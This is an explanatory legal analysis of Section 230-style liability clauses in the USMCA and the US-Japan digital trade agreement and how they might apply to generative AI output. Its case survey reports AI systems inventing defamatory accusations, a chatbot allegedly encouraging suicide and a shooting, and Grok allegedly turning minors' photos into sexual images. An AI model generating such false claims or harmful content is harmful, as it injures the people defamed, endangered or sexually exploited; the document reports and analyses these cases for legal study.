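# Section 230-style immunity in trade agreements and liability for generative AI

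## What do the two agreements say about liability for online content?

Two trade agreements restrict how governments may hold online services liable for material that other people put online. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA, which Canada calls CUSMA) replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) on 1 July 2020. The United States and Japan signed the US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement (the US-Japan agreement) on 7 October 2019, and it took effect on 1 January 2020. The relevant provisions are USMCA Article 19.17 and Article 18 of the US-Japan agreement, together "the clauses". Both follow Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 closely but not word for word. Neither mentions artificial intelligence, but they are relevant to AI because courts and legislatures are now deciding who is liable for the harm when an AI model writes something false or dangerous,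 and the four governments have promised to keep their liability rules within certain limits.

### Section 230 and what a treaty does with it

If a user of a review site falsely writes that a named dentist sells drugs, the dentist can sue the user for defamation. Whether the dentist could also sue the site used to depend, in American law, on whether the site was more like a newspaper or a newsstand. A newspaper that repeats a libel is liable as if it had written it, while a newsstand is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), an overview for members of Congress, describes two early cases that split on this question. In 1991 a federal court likened the online service CompuServe to a newsstand. In 1995 a New York court likened its competitor Prodigy to a newspaper because Prodigy screened its message boards with software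 and had "Board Leaders" who removed offensive posts. Companies that moderated their boards therefore ran a greater legal risk than those that didn't, and Congress wrote Section 230 partly to reverse the Prodigy ruling.

The statute, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, has two operative rules. Subsection (c)(1) forbids treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider". This rule defeats the dentist's claim against the site but not the claim against the user. Under subsection (c)(2), if the site removes the post in good faith because it finds the post objectionable, the author cannot hold the site liable. The subsection also protects suppliers of filtering tools.

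Courts read (c)(1) broadly from early on. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an unknown user had posted advertisements for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing that listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran complained, AOL took the advertisement down, and a similar one appeared. Zeran argued that once AOL knew about the advertisements, it had at least the same duty as a newsstand. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the statute bars suits over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to withdraw a post. Most other appeals courts adopted this reading, although the Congressional Research Service sees signs of a narrower one in some later cases.

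The parties to a trade agreement are states, which make promises to each other about their "measures". The US-Japan agreement defines these to include laws, regulations, procedures, decisions and administrative action. Suppose the dentist practises in Toronto and a Canadian court makes the site pay damages as though it had written the post. The site and the dentist can't have broken the USMCA, because only the member states owe duties under it. But the United States or Mexico could complain that the rule the court applied is a measure Canada promised not to maintain.

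### Article 19.17, paragraph by paragraph

The article is in the USMCA's Chapter 19, *Digital Trade*, which covers measures that "affect trade by electronic means" and excludes government procurement. In paragraph 1, the parties say that interactive computer services are vital to the growth of digital trade, including for small and medium-sized firms. That paragraph imposes no duty, but paragraph 2 opens with "To that end", so interpreters can read the duty in paragraph 2 in light of that purpose.

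Paragraph 2 bars governments from holding a host liable as if it were the author. No party may have laws or other measures that treat the supplier or user of an interactive computer service "as an information content provider in ..." related to information that the service stores, processes, transmits, distributes or makes available. The chapter defines an interactive computer service as a system or service that "provides or enables electronic access by multiple users to ...". An information content provider is any person or entity that creates or develops, wholly or partly, information provided through the Internet or another interactive computer service.

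The paragraph ends with an authorship exception, which removes protection "to the extent" that the supplier or user has itself created or developed the information, in whole or in part. This wording implies that a supplier can lose protection for some content and keep it for the rest. If the review site put its own headline, "Local dentist deals drugs", above the user's post, a government could hold the site liable for the headline without holding it liable for the post. Under footnote 7, a party may comply through statutes, regulations or existing legal doctrines as judges apply them, so the article does not oblige Canada or Mexico to pass a copy of Section 230.

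Paragraph 3 forbids a party to impose liability on a service for voluntarily restricting access to material that the service "considers to be harmful or objectionable". The service's own opinion of the material is enough, provided it acts in good faith. The same protection covers those who give others the technical means to block material.

Under paragraph 4, the article does not apply to measures pertaining to intellectual property, so it leaves copyright and trademark liability unchanged. It also does not prevent a party from "enforcing any criminal law", or a service from complying with a specific, lawful order of a law-enforcement authority. Footnote 8 requires measures involving such orders to be consistent with paragraph 2 wherever that paragraph applies. The apparent aim is to stop a government from using police orders to bring back liability that it has given up in its civil law.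 The criminal-law exception plainly covers a prosecution, but a victim's private suit for damages over the same conduct is hard to describe as a government enforcing criminal law.

That gap helps to explain why paragraph 5 makes the article subject to Annex 19-A. In 2018 Congress amended Section 230 through the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which among other things lets certain trafficking victims bring civil claims against online services. The annex confirms that the USMCA's general exceptions apply to Article 19.17, including the one for measures necessary to protect public morals. The parties also agree in the annex that this exception covers measures necessary to combat online sex trafficking, prostitution and the sexual exploitation of children, and they name FOSTA and Mexico's general law on human trafficking as examples. A government that legislates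 on a different harm could not rely on that agreement and would have to show that the exception applies.

The rest of the annex concerns Mexico, to which Article 19.17 did not apply until 1 July 2023, three years after the agreement entered into force. The parties accept that Articles 145 and 146 of Mexico's telecommunications law, its rules on network neutrality, are compatible with paragraph 3, and they presume the same of regulations made under those articles. Without that understanding, the rules' ban on blocking lawful traffic might have conflicted with a service's right under paragraph 3 to block whatever it finds objectionable. Mexico is to comply with paragraph 3 in a way that is both effective and consistent with Articles 6 and 7 of its constitution, which protect free expression.

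### How the treaty text differs from the statute

| Point | Section 230 | Article 19.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden treatment | as "the publisher or speaker" of another's information | as "an information content provider" in determining liability for harms |
| Content provider | one "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information | one who "creates or develops" it, in whole or in part |
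| Protected service | any "information service, system, or access software provider" giving many users access to a server | "a system or service" doing the same |
| Removable material | six listed kinds, from obscene to harassing, "or otherwise objectionable" | "harmful or objectionable" |
| Criminal law left intact | federal statutes | "any criminal law" |

Probably the largest change is that Article 19.17 omits Section 230's phrase "publisher or speaker." The phrase comes from defamation law, and *Zeran* relies on it. Publishers decide what to carry and what to withdraw, so a suit over such a decision treats the service as a publisher. Article 19.17 instead forbids treating the service as the material's creator. Its wording can be read to let a government keep a notice-based rule of the kind *Zeran* rejected, since a law that made a site liable for a libel it knew about and left up would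 arguably treat the site as a newsstand, responsible for its own inaction, and not as the author. The wording equally supports the view that the article bars such rules. Paragraph 2 covers harms from information that a service merely stores or makes available, as newsstands and hosts do, and very few laws call a host an author outright, so an article limited to those laws would forbid almost nothing.

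Article 19.17 also omits the word "another". Section 230(c)(1) protects a service only against liability for information from *another* content provider. Article 19.17 starts with a general prohibition and withdraws the protection to the extent that the service made the material itself. Both provisions give the same result for the post about the dentist, but they can give different results where there is no apparent second author, as may happen with text that an AI model generates.

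The change from "responsible" to "creates or develops" may narrow the authorship exception and so widen the protection. If a site pays a freelancer to invent bad reviews, the site is responsible for their creation, even though the freelancer created them. A government defending its law would argue that commissioning a text partly develops it, which seems the better view in this easy case. Harder cases would depend on how broadly "develops" is read, since neither text defines it. According to the Congressional Research Service, American courts already ask whether the service developed the content at issue, which suggests that the two formulas will often produce the same result.

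The treaty's shorter definition of a service probably excludes few companies that the statute covers. American courts have applied the statute's definition to Google, Facebook, Amazon, web hosts and broadband companies, all of which give many users access to a server, as the treaty requires. The treaty omits the "access software provider", a maker of tools that, in the words of the U.S. Code, may "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". The statute expressly covers a firm selling a filter that runs wholly on the customer's own machine, but the treaty may not. The statute's list of functions also shows that Congress thought selecting and digesting content compatible with protection. Article 19.17 has no equally explicit language, though its reference to information "processed" by a service covers some of the same activities.

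The USMCA also differs from Section 230 in letting courts issue injunctions that require platforms to remove content, according to *230-esque Language in the USMCA* (Fjeld, 2020). Fjeld is reporting a result from *CDA 230 Goes North American* (Krishnamurthy, Lenner and colleagues, 2020), which examined the article's effects for law clinics at the University of Ottawa and Harvard. The limiting phrase "in determining liability for harms" supports this reading, since a judge can order a post's removal without holding the host liable.

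The treaty exempts all criminal law, whereas Section 230 leaves federal criminal statutes intact but overrides inconsistent state law, apart from certain sex-trafficking charges. Section 230 also has an exception for communications-privacy law, which the treaty's Article 19.17 lacks.

*Crucial USMCA Intermediary Protections Are Consistent with U.S. Law*, a post on the technology-industry blog Disruptive Competition Project, calls these departures from the American text "functionally equivalent". Critics feared that dropping the statute's list of adjectives would license political censorship, and the post notes in response that American courts already read "otherwise objectionable" more broadly than the list. This is a good answer for removal decisions, but the post compares only paragraph 3 with (c)(2), and the changes with real consequences are in paragraph 2.

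### The agreement with Japan

Article 18 of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Agreement Between Japan and the United States of America Concerning Digital Trade* (2019) repeats the first four paragraphs of the USMCA's Article 19.17 almost verbatim, and the two key terms have the same definitions. The public-morals understanding moves from an annex to a footnote, which names FOSTA but no Japanese law. Another footnote allows compliance through existing legal doctrines, as in the USMCA. Article 18 gives neither side a delay and has no counterpart to the Mexican provisions. It also lacks the USMCA's footnote 8, which expressly states that measures behind law-enforcement orders must respect paragraph 2. The agreement as a whole excludes services supplied in the exercise of governmental authority.

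Two other facts limit what readers can infer from the English wording. The Japanese text is equally authentic, so an argument that relies on the difference between "responsible" and "creates" would also have to work in Japanese. The USTR's *U.S.-Japan Digital Trade Agreement Text*, the US trade negotiators' page, also lists a separate side letter on interactive computer services, which is relevant to what Japan must do to comply.

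### How the clauses got in

The three North American governments signed the first version of the USMCA, which included Article 19.17, on 30 November 2018. Technology companies wanted the provision because they sell abroad and prefer familiar liability rules there. Startups wanted it too, and Engine's *Don't expand the USMCA grievance list* endorsed the view of Eric Goldman, a law professor who specialises in Section 230, that the article would lower barriers for firms entering new markets.

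The US Trade Representative, Robert Lighthizer, gave narrower grounds for putting the policy into trade agreements. In the House Ways and Means Committee's *Questions for the Record for Ambassador Robert E. Lighthizer* (2019), Representative Linda Sánchez asked why his office was doing this now, when the policy had been US law since 1996. Lighthizer replied that Congress had instructed negotiators to seek provisions consistent with US law, and that NAFTA had no such provisions because it predated the statute and digital trade rules were less developed then.

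Consistency with US law worried members of Congress, because they were thinking of changing that law. On 6 August 2019 Frank Pallone, the Democratic chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Greg Walden, its senior Republican, wrote to Lighthizer. They took no side on Section 230 itself but thought it inappropriate to export the language while Congress was still debating it, according to the committee's summary of the letter, *Pallone and Walden Urge Lighthizer Not to Include Section 230 in Trade* (2019). The Hill's *Cruz calls on trade rep to remove tech legal shield from agreements* reports that in November Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, warned of a "terrible dilemma" in which Congress must either leave the technology companies alone or revise the statute and put the United States in breach.

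Supporters denied that any such dilemma existed. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Setting the Digital Standard for U.S. Trade Agreements* argued that Article 19.17 is more general than the statute and that the public-morals exception leaves Congress room to act. Boehm (2019), in *Pelosi Reportedly Wants To Strip Online Free Speech Protections From Trade Deal*, observed that NAFTA's intellectual-property rules had never stopped Congress from amending copyright law. Congress can amend Section 230 whatever the treaty says, as Boehm maintained, but Cruz's concern was what the United States would then owe its treaty partners. That depends on the amendment, since only some changes to the statute would fit within Article 19.17.

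By December, opposition had spread well beyond Congress. Axios' *Tech's liability shield becomes trade-deal flashpoint* lists as opponents record companies, which feared other countries would apply the language in ways that weakened copyright, and the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE, which singled out Airbnb. Walden, meanwhile, had announced support for the USMCA and said the August letter was about consulting the committee on future agreements.

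House Speaker Nancy Pelosi tried and failed to have the article removed in the final days of talks over a revised USMCA. She had already promised Lighthizer that House Democrats would raise only the environment, medicines, workers' rights and enforcement. On 10 December, she called the provision "a real gift to Big Tech" and said she had come to the issue too late (Speaker Pelosi's office, *Transcript of Speaker Pelosi Press Conference Announcing New USMCA Agreement*, 2019). Cruz voted for the revised agreement but insisted that the provision was a mistake (Sen. Ted Cruz's office, *Sen. Cruz Applauds Senate Passage of USMCA*). In May 2021, the leaders of the Energy and Commerce Committee, Pallone and McMorris Rodgers (2021), wrote to the next Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, with much the same objection to including such language in any future deal.

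## Do the clauses protect what an AI model generates?

The clauses probably don't protect a company from liability for a falsehood that its own AI model makes up, but they probably do when the model only passes on what somebody else wrote. Neither agreement addresses this directly, so the answer depends on three questions drawn from the text: whether the product is an interactive computer service, whether the harm relates to information that the service makes available, and whether the supplier created or developed that information, in whole or in part. The first two are easy to answer for most AI products, and the dispute is about the third.

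### The three questions applied to a chatbot

A chatbot that runs on a company's servers almost literally fits the definition of an interactive computer service in *Digital Trade*, the USMCA chapter, because many users reach a computer server through it. The definition sets no condition about what the server does or whose material it holds, so it covers a server that generates replies as readily as one that stores posts.

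Output is also information in the ordinary sense, and the service makes it available to whoever asked. The words "related to" are broad enough to cover more than defamation. If a chatbot states the wrong dose of a medicine and the user takes it, the injury relates to the information. But the clauses only forbid a government to treat the supplier *as an information content provider* when it assigns liability. A product liability law arguably treats the supplier as a manufacturer, a role the clauses don't mention. That argument is weaker where the only defect is in the words the product generates, because a panel of trade arbitrators could then find that the law in effect treats the supplier as an information content provider.

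The answer to the third question depends on the authorship exception. In ordinary English, a firm that builds and runs a machine for writing text has created the text, even if nobody at the firm chose or knew of the words. Neither "created" nor "developed" requires knowledge or intent.

Suppliers nevertheless have an argument under the treaty that they lack under Section 230. An information content provider must be "a person or entity", which a model is not. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) described AI systems as conduits for the speech in their training data, their developers' training choices and random variation. If a false sentence results mostly from random variation, arguably nobody created it. Section 230 would not protect the supplier in that case, because it requires another content provider. Article 19.17 has no such requirement,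 so the supplier would keep its protection. A panel would probably avoid giving a model's invention the same protection as a user's post by holding that whoever operates the model creates its output, though the text does not require that reading.

An AI model's output usually has several contributors. Suppose a user invents a claim that a named dentist sells drugs and asks a chatbot for a review saying so, and the model adds that police raided the surgery in March. If "to the extent" applies to each statement separately, as with the review site's headline, a government can hold the supplier liable for the claim about the raid but not for the claim about drug dealing. The sentences that state the drug allegation are harder, because the idea is the user's but the wording is the model's. A government would stress "in part" and argue that the supplier helped to create every sentence. The supplier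 would reply that "to the extent" would then have almost no effect. One could also read "to the extent" as dividing the damages by share of authorship, but the article contains no method for doing so.

### The argument over Section 230

When a service and a user both shape a piece of content, American courts ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes it unlawful. If a user posts a libel about a dentist, a site that corrects the spelling has not contributed to the libel, but a site that adds a false claim about a police raid has. Services respond that they provide "neutral tools", and that a company offering everyone the same tool does not develop what a particular user makes with it. This argument is plainly right for a word processor but less convincing for a chatbot, which supplies most of the words.

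The case against immunity starts from how language models work. Henderson and colleagues explain that a model predicts the next words from the prompt and from what it has already generated, and generally does not copy any particular work. They report that an older version of ChatGPT described Lemley, a law professor, as liable for misappropriating trade secrets. No such finding existed, but the model may have made the connection because Lemley had written academic articles about trade secrets. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, also thinks it does not cover the companies behind chatbots, according to Reason. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, though a remark at a hearing is not binding.

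Defenders of immunity can say that a chatbot generates nothing until a user asks, and that its answers rearrange what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* calls the second point the "remix" argument and replies that it should fail whenever the plaintiff can prove that the falsehood existed nowhere before the chatbot published it. The Lemley example seems to be such a case. The reply is weaker when the falsehood was already online and the model reworded it.

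Henderson and colleagues opposed both blanket immunity and blanket liability, and argued that the legal analysis depends on the system's design. They separately considered a model trained on the internet, a system that only quotes, one that retrieves documents before it answers, and one that its developers have adjusted using human feedback. These distinctions also apply to the treaty. When a system only quotes, the people it quotes created the content. Developers who use human feedback help shape the kind of answer a model gives, although training a model to be polite does not contribute to a particular libel.

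### What American courts have decided

The most direct ruling is in *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors said that advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had drawn them into a scheme to inflate a Chinese penny stock, and that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated some of the text and images. In March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, rejected Meta's Section 230 defence at the pleading stage, where a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Seeborg wrote that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' "inspiration", but that the language "is still the creation of Meta". On the same day Seeborg upheld the defence in *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over similar scams. The plaintiffs in that case complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. The scammers alone had written the advertisements, and Meta's tools were "content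 neutral".

Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggested that one can read *Bouck* as denying immunity for anything new that a model generates, while keeping it for text that the model repeats verbatim from its index or from the user. The ruling has limited weight as precedent. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, call its conclusion "unprecedented", and Seeborg dismissed the case anyway in June. Seeborg reasoned that if Meta had helped to write the false advertisements, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars bringing such suits under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar cases on the same ground in July.

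Appeals courts may take a long time to reach the question. In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal a refusal of Section 230 immunity. As a result, an appeals court would normally review a ruling like the one in *Bouck* only after the case ended. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Cope (2026) criticised the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* because it makes early dismissal harder to obtain.

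Courts have decided the reported defamation cases over chatbots on grounds other than immunity. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements by its AI tools, including invented accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. Google moved to dismiss, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. The Delaware judge, Adams (2026), denied the motion in July in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The opinion does not discuss Section 230, and Google assumed for the motion that AI output "can be defamatory". Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck had earlier brought a similar case against Meta but dropped it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, which Adams distinguished, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on defamation grounds. The evidence showed that the user had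 seen disclaimers and that a reasonable reader would not have believed the output, and Walters had no evidence of actual malice.

Another suit against Google has produced only a procedural ruling so far. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, says Google's AI showed customers a false claim that the company faced a state lawsuit over deceptive sales, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had asked too late to move the case out of state court, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported.

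The best-known chatbot-suicide case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, did not test the immunity either. A commentator told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not claimed Section 230 as a defence, and took this as a sign that AI companies doubt it would work. The family argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026. In another lawsuit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has moved to dismiss, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

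Companies have tactical reasons not to invoke Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* points out that a company has little to gain from risking a bad ruling on immunity if it can win by arguing that no reasonable person would take the output as fact. Plaintiffs also avoid the statute by pleading product defects. So the defence's absence from so many cases is weak evidence about whether it would succeed.

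Suits over sexual deepfakes could change this. Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026) reported in March that three Tennessee teenagers were suing Elon Musk's company xAI because its chatbot Grok had allegedly turned their photographs into child sexual abuse material. The reported rulings in a separate proposed class action in San José are procedural. The judge let the plaintiffs use pseudonyms, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), and later refused to pause the case or send it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In another Grok suit, a New York judge likewise addressed only the transfer to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). xAI has had more success against legislation. In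 October a federal appeals court temporarily blocked Minnesota's ban on AI-generated nude images, but xAI had challenged the ban as unconstitutional, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

### Why a trade panel need not follow American courts

Even a Supreme Court ruling on Section 230 would not settle what the clauses mean. A panel interprets a treaty from the ordinary meaning of its words, in their context and in light of its purpose, and looks for what all the parties agreed. Canada, Mexico and Japan agreed to the text of the clauses, not to American judges' decisions about a differently worded statute, and they kept the freedom to comply through their own legal doctrines. Another party could also challenge an American judgment, so treating it as the authority on the treaty would let the United States judge its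 own compliance.

American decisions could still persuade a panel. The negotiators took the words "in whole or in part" from a statute that already had two decades of case law, and a panel might use that case law to work out what they meant. That would be a reason to follow the older decisions on material contribution, but little reason to follow *Bouck*, which was decided more than seven years after the three governments signed the first version of the USMCA.

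### Six cases

**An invented accusation.** Wolf River's allegations describe the simplest case. Google's search engine is an interactive computer service, and the lost contracts relate to information it made available. If no web page ever reported the state lawsuit, the only identifiable source is the system that Google trained and operates. A government could therefore hold the supplier liable, unless a panel accepted that nobody created the statement. The supplier has a stronger case if the user put the accusation in the prompt and the model only repeated it.

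When an AI search summary quotes a web page, the page's author created the quoted words, so the supplier should keep its protection for an accurate quotation even if the page is libellous. Paraphrase is riskier because any overstatement is the supplier's contribution. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes plaintiffs who complain that AI summaries overstated the allegations in published documents. The same post mentions *Battle v. Microsoft*, in which the output allegedly merged documents about two people with similar names. Every sentence in such an output might be accurate and come from somebody else, but the supplier would have contributed the false combination.

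Two rulings about compiled material support treating the summary as new information. Goldman (2026) reports in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* that an American court held that the data company LiveRamp was itself the content provider of dossiers it sold, because it was at least partly responsible for creating them. Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that a German court called one of Google's AI Overviews "a self-contained statement" and ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims in it. Google said it would appeal. Germany is not a party to either agreement, so a panel could use the German ruling only as an example of the reasoning.

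When a chatbot encourages self-harm, the user's messages steer the conversation, but the supplier's model writes the encouragement. That should be enough for the authorship exception to apply. The supplier has a better argument if another member of the public designed the character and instructed it to praise suicide, because that person developed part of the harmful material, though the model still generated the particular replies. A government could also defend its law without the exception by arguing that a rule about unsafe design treats the company as a manufacturer. That argument would support a requirement to interrupt such conversations and show a crisis line better than it would support damages for a specific sentence.

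**A social network that hosts users' AI images.** If a user makes a fake nude with one company's software and uploads it to another company's network, the network did not create the image and has the same protection as for any other post. X's position is different because Grok operates inside it. According to KQED, users could tag Grok under a woman's photograph with an instruction such as "Remove her clothes", and the altered image would appear publicly in reply. The user chose the victim and the act, which supports a neutral-tools defence. But the company's model generated the image, including the nudity that makes it harmful.

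A Minnesota judge rejected X's claim that Section 230 overrides the state's law on sharing election deepfakes, MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports. The law makes sharing them a crime in certain circumstances, so prosecutions under it would also fall within the treaty's exception for criminal law. In California, platforms argued that AB 2655, another election-deepfake law, treated them as publishers of their users' content. The judge ruled for the challengers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. A law like AB 2655 would be a more plausible target for a treaty complaint if it made a platform pay damages for images it had no part in making.

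**A business that deploys another firm's model.** Suppose the dentist's practice puts a chatbot on its website and rents the model from a developer. Both supply a service, the developer to the practice and the practice to its patients, and each could say that the other created a harmful answer. The words "in whole or in part" let a government reject both arguments, since the developer trained the model and the practice may have written its instructions and chosen its documents. A practice that wrote nothing and only connected the model to its website can fairly claim that it created none of the output. That claim would not help much if the chatbot promised a patient a free crown, because a court that enforced the promise would be treating the practice as a party to a contract, which the clauses do not forbid.

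**Downloadable model weights.** Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and some developers publish them so that anyone can run the model. When a user runs the model on a laptop with no connection to a server, there is no interactive computer service, so the clauses do not limit the developer's liability for the output. A website that distributes the weights is such a service, and it did not create the files that others upload to it. If the output harms someone, the site could argue that the clauses protect it because the harm relates to weights it made available. The developer could not make that argument because it created the file. A business that runs the same weights on a server for its customers supplies an interactive computer service and faces the same difficulties over authorship as the dentist's practice.

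## How binding are the clauses, and how long will they last?

Only governments can enforce the clauses. An American AI company that lost a defamation suit in Toronto would have to persuade the US government to complain to the Canadian government, and US officials might prefer to focus on trade disputes over dairy or cars.

### Complaints between governments

Under Chapter 31 of the USMCA, the complaining government first asks for consultations. If these don't settle the matter within 75 days, it can ask for a panel, normally of five people, which decides whether the measure breaks the agreement. The two governments then have 45 days to agree on a solution. If they fail, the complaining government may suspend trade benefits of equivalent effect, for instance by raising tariffs. The panel can't strike down the law, reverse the judgment or compensate the company. The limit of equivalent effect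 also makes small cases unattractive, since the dispute may cost more than a single defamation verdict costs American suppliers.

By the end of 2024, panels had decided five disputes under this procedure, and none concerned Article 19.17. Two were about Canadian dairy quotas, and the others were about American tariffs on solar panels, the rules for counting a car's North American content, and Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified corn. Mexico withdrew its corn restrictions within weeks of losing. The United States lost the car case in a ruling published in January 2023 and had not adopted the panel's interpretation two years later.

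A Canadian AI company sued in Canada is in a weaker position than an American one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue that the article's wording protects domestic services too, because it forbids certain measures outright, whereas the USMCA's telecommunications chapter grants rights to "any enterprise of another Party". But they think a government is very unlikely to start a dispute over how another government treats its own companies.

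The US-Japan agreement has no dispute-settlement article. If Japan broke Article 18, the United States could protest, threaten tariffs or leave the agreement on four months' notice.

### What a company can argue in court

An AI company can't use the USMCA as a defence in an American court, because Congress ruled this out when it implemented the agreement. Under the U.S. Code's *Approval of, and General Provisions Relating to, the USMCA*, a provision of the agreement has no effect if it is inconsistent with any U.S. law. It also says that only the federal government has a cause of action or a defence under the agreement, or may challenge a federal, state or local body's actions for breaking it, and that a court can declare a state law invalid on that ground only if the federal government sues. So if California made developers liable for what their chatbots write, a developer could invoke Section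 230 but not Article 19.17.

The United States did not have to change its law, because Section 230 already gives more protection than the article requires. If Congress repealed Section 230, the federal government could still sue a state whose courts held a Canadian or Mexican platform liable for its users' posts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this power a limited backstop, and an administration that had supported the repeal would have little reason to sue.

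Canadian courts give treaties somewhat more weight. A treaty has no force there beyond what the implementing legislation provides, and Canada's USMCA act doesn't mention Article 19.17. But judges presume that an ambiguous statute complies with Canada's international obligations, so a company can cite the article to support its preferred reading. A clear statute prevails over the treaty, so a clearly worded AI liability law would bind a chatbot company in a Canadian court even if the law broke the USMCA.

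The act's silence suggests that Ottawa thought Canadian law already complied, or that judges could make it comply, as footnote 7 allows. Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded the opposite about the common-law provinces (all but Quebec), relying mainly on two defamation cases. In *Baglow v. Smith*, an Ontario court found that the administrators of an online forum could be liable as publishers of a user's post because they had left it up after a complaint. The administrators escaped liability only because the post counted as fair comment. In *Holden v. Hanlon*, a British Columbia court held a website's operator liable together with the author, since the operator knew of the libel and refused to remove it. Footnote 7 does not resolve this objection, because both courts accepted that operators can be liable for content written by others.

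The objection is weaker than it looks, however, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues accept a rule with much the same practical effect. The Law Commission of Ontario proposed that platforms pass complaints on to the author of a post and remove the post if the author doesn't reply. A platform that failed to do so would owe the victim damages fixed by statute. Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider this compatible with Article 19.17 because the platform would be liable for ignoring the procedure, not for the post. In *Holden*, too, the operator was liable because it ignored a complaint. The main legal difference is that the court called the operator a publisher and made it share the author's liability.

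### Google's treaty defence in Quebec

A Quebec case tested whether that difference matters. In 2006 a former employee posted a false claim that a businessman, whom the courts call A.B., had been convicted of child molestation. For some years Google removed the link from its Canadian search results when A.B. asked. In 2015 it decided to keep the link and remove only the title, the excerpt and the stored copy of the page. A.B. sued, and Google argued that Quebec law had to be read consistently with Article 19.17, which it said required immunity as broad as Section 230.

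In March 2023 the trial judge, Azimuddin Hussain, rejected the defence and awarded A.B. C$500,000. The Canadian technology lawyer Sookman (2023), in *Google liable for $500,000 in damages for not delisting defamatory information*, described four reasons. The main one was that Google's liability did not rest on treating it as an information content provider. Quebec's information-technology statute protects a search engine unless it learns that its service is assisting an illicit activity and fails to act promptly. Google had breached this duty to act promptly, which applies to it as an intermediary. Hussain also said that the treaty does not require an immunity identical to Section 230 and that the public-morals exception applied anyway. He added, in a remark that did not decide the case, that a federal treaty does not displace provincial defamation law.

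The last of these points would not help Canada before a trade panel, because a state can't excuse a breach of a treaty by citing its own constitution. The public-morals point is also doubtful, since protecting one man's reputation is very different from the sex-trafficking laws that the governments named as examples. The main reason is much stronger. If a panel accepted it, a government could require an AI company to stop repeating a falsehood once somebody had proved it false, and make the company pay if it didn't, without deciding who created the output.

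In *Did US Style Section 230 Internet Platform Immunities Sneak into Canada*, Stephens (2023) concluded from this judgment that they did not. One trial court's decision is too little to support that conclusion, and the court's view would not bind a panel.

In February 2026 the Quebec Court of Appeal upheld Google's liability in *A.B. c. Google* (2026). It cut the compensation to C$25,000 but added C$1.5 million in punitive damages. In its reasoning on Google's fault, the court relied on the Quebec statute and did not discuss the USMCA. It did observe that Quebec had struck a different balance from the United States, which gives intermediaries greater immunity.

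Sookman (2026), in *Quebec IT Framework Act decision impact on search engines*, argues that the appeal ruling may conflict with Article 19.17. On this view, the statute only removes an immunity, and any liability must come from another law, such as the Civil Code. Sookman also objects that the court never decided whether Google acted as a content provider or a passive intermediary when it showed a bare link. Under Hussain's reasoning, the court didn't need to decide this, because the duty applied to Google as an intermediary. A better argument for Google is that making a search engine pay damages for harm caused by someone else's post treats it, in effect, as the post's author.

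### Japan's side letter

The side letter between the United States and Japan supports the Quebec judges, although it concerns the other agreement. On the day of signing, Lighthizer and Japan's ambassador in Washington exchanged letters that are themselves a binding agreement (Lighthizer and Sugiyama, 2019). Both accepted that the two countries' liability rules differ, that Japan's 2001 act on the liability of internet providers is "not inconsistent" with Article 18, and that Japan "need not change its existing legal system" to comply.

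The 2001 act is notice-based. A host can be liable for a user's post if it could have stopped the post from spreading and knew, or had good reason to know, that the post violated someone's rights. The United States thus agreed that a rule resembling Quebec's is compatible with a clause worded almost exactly like Article 19.17. Canada could cite this as evidence of what American negotiators thought the words meant. The United States would reply that Canada is not a party to the letter, and that Japan would have had little reason to ask for one if the text had plainly allowed its law.

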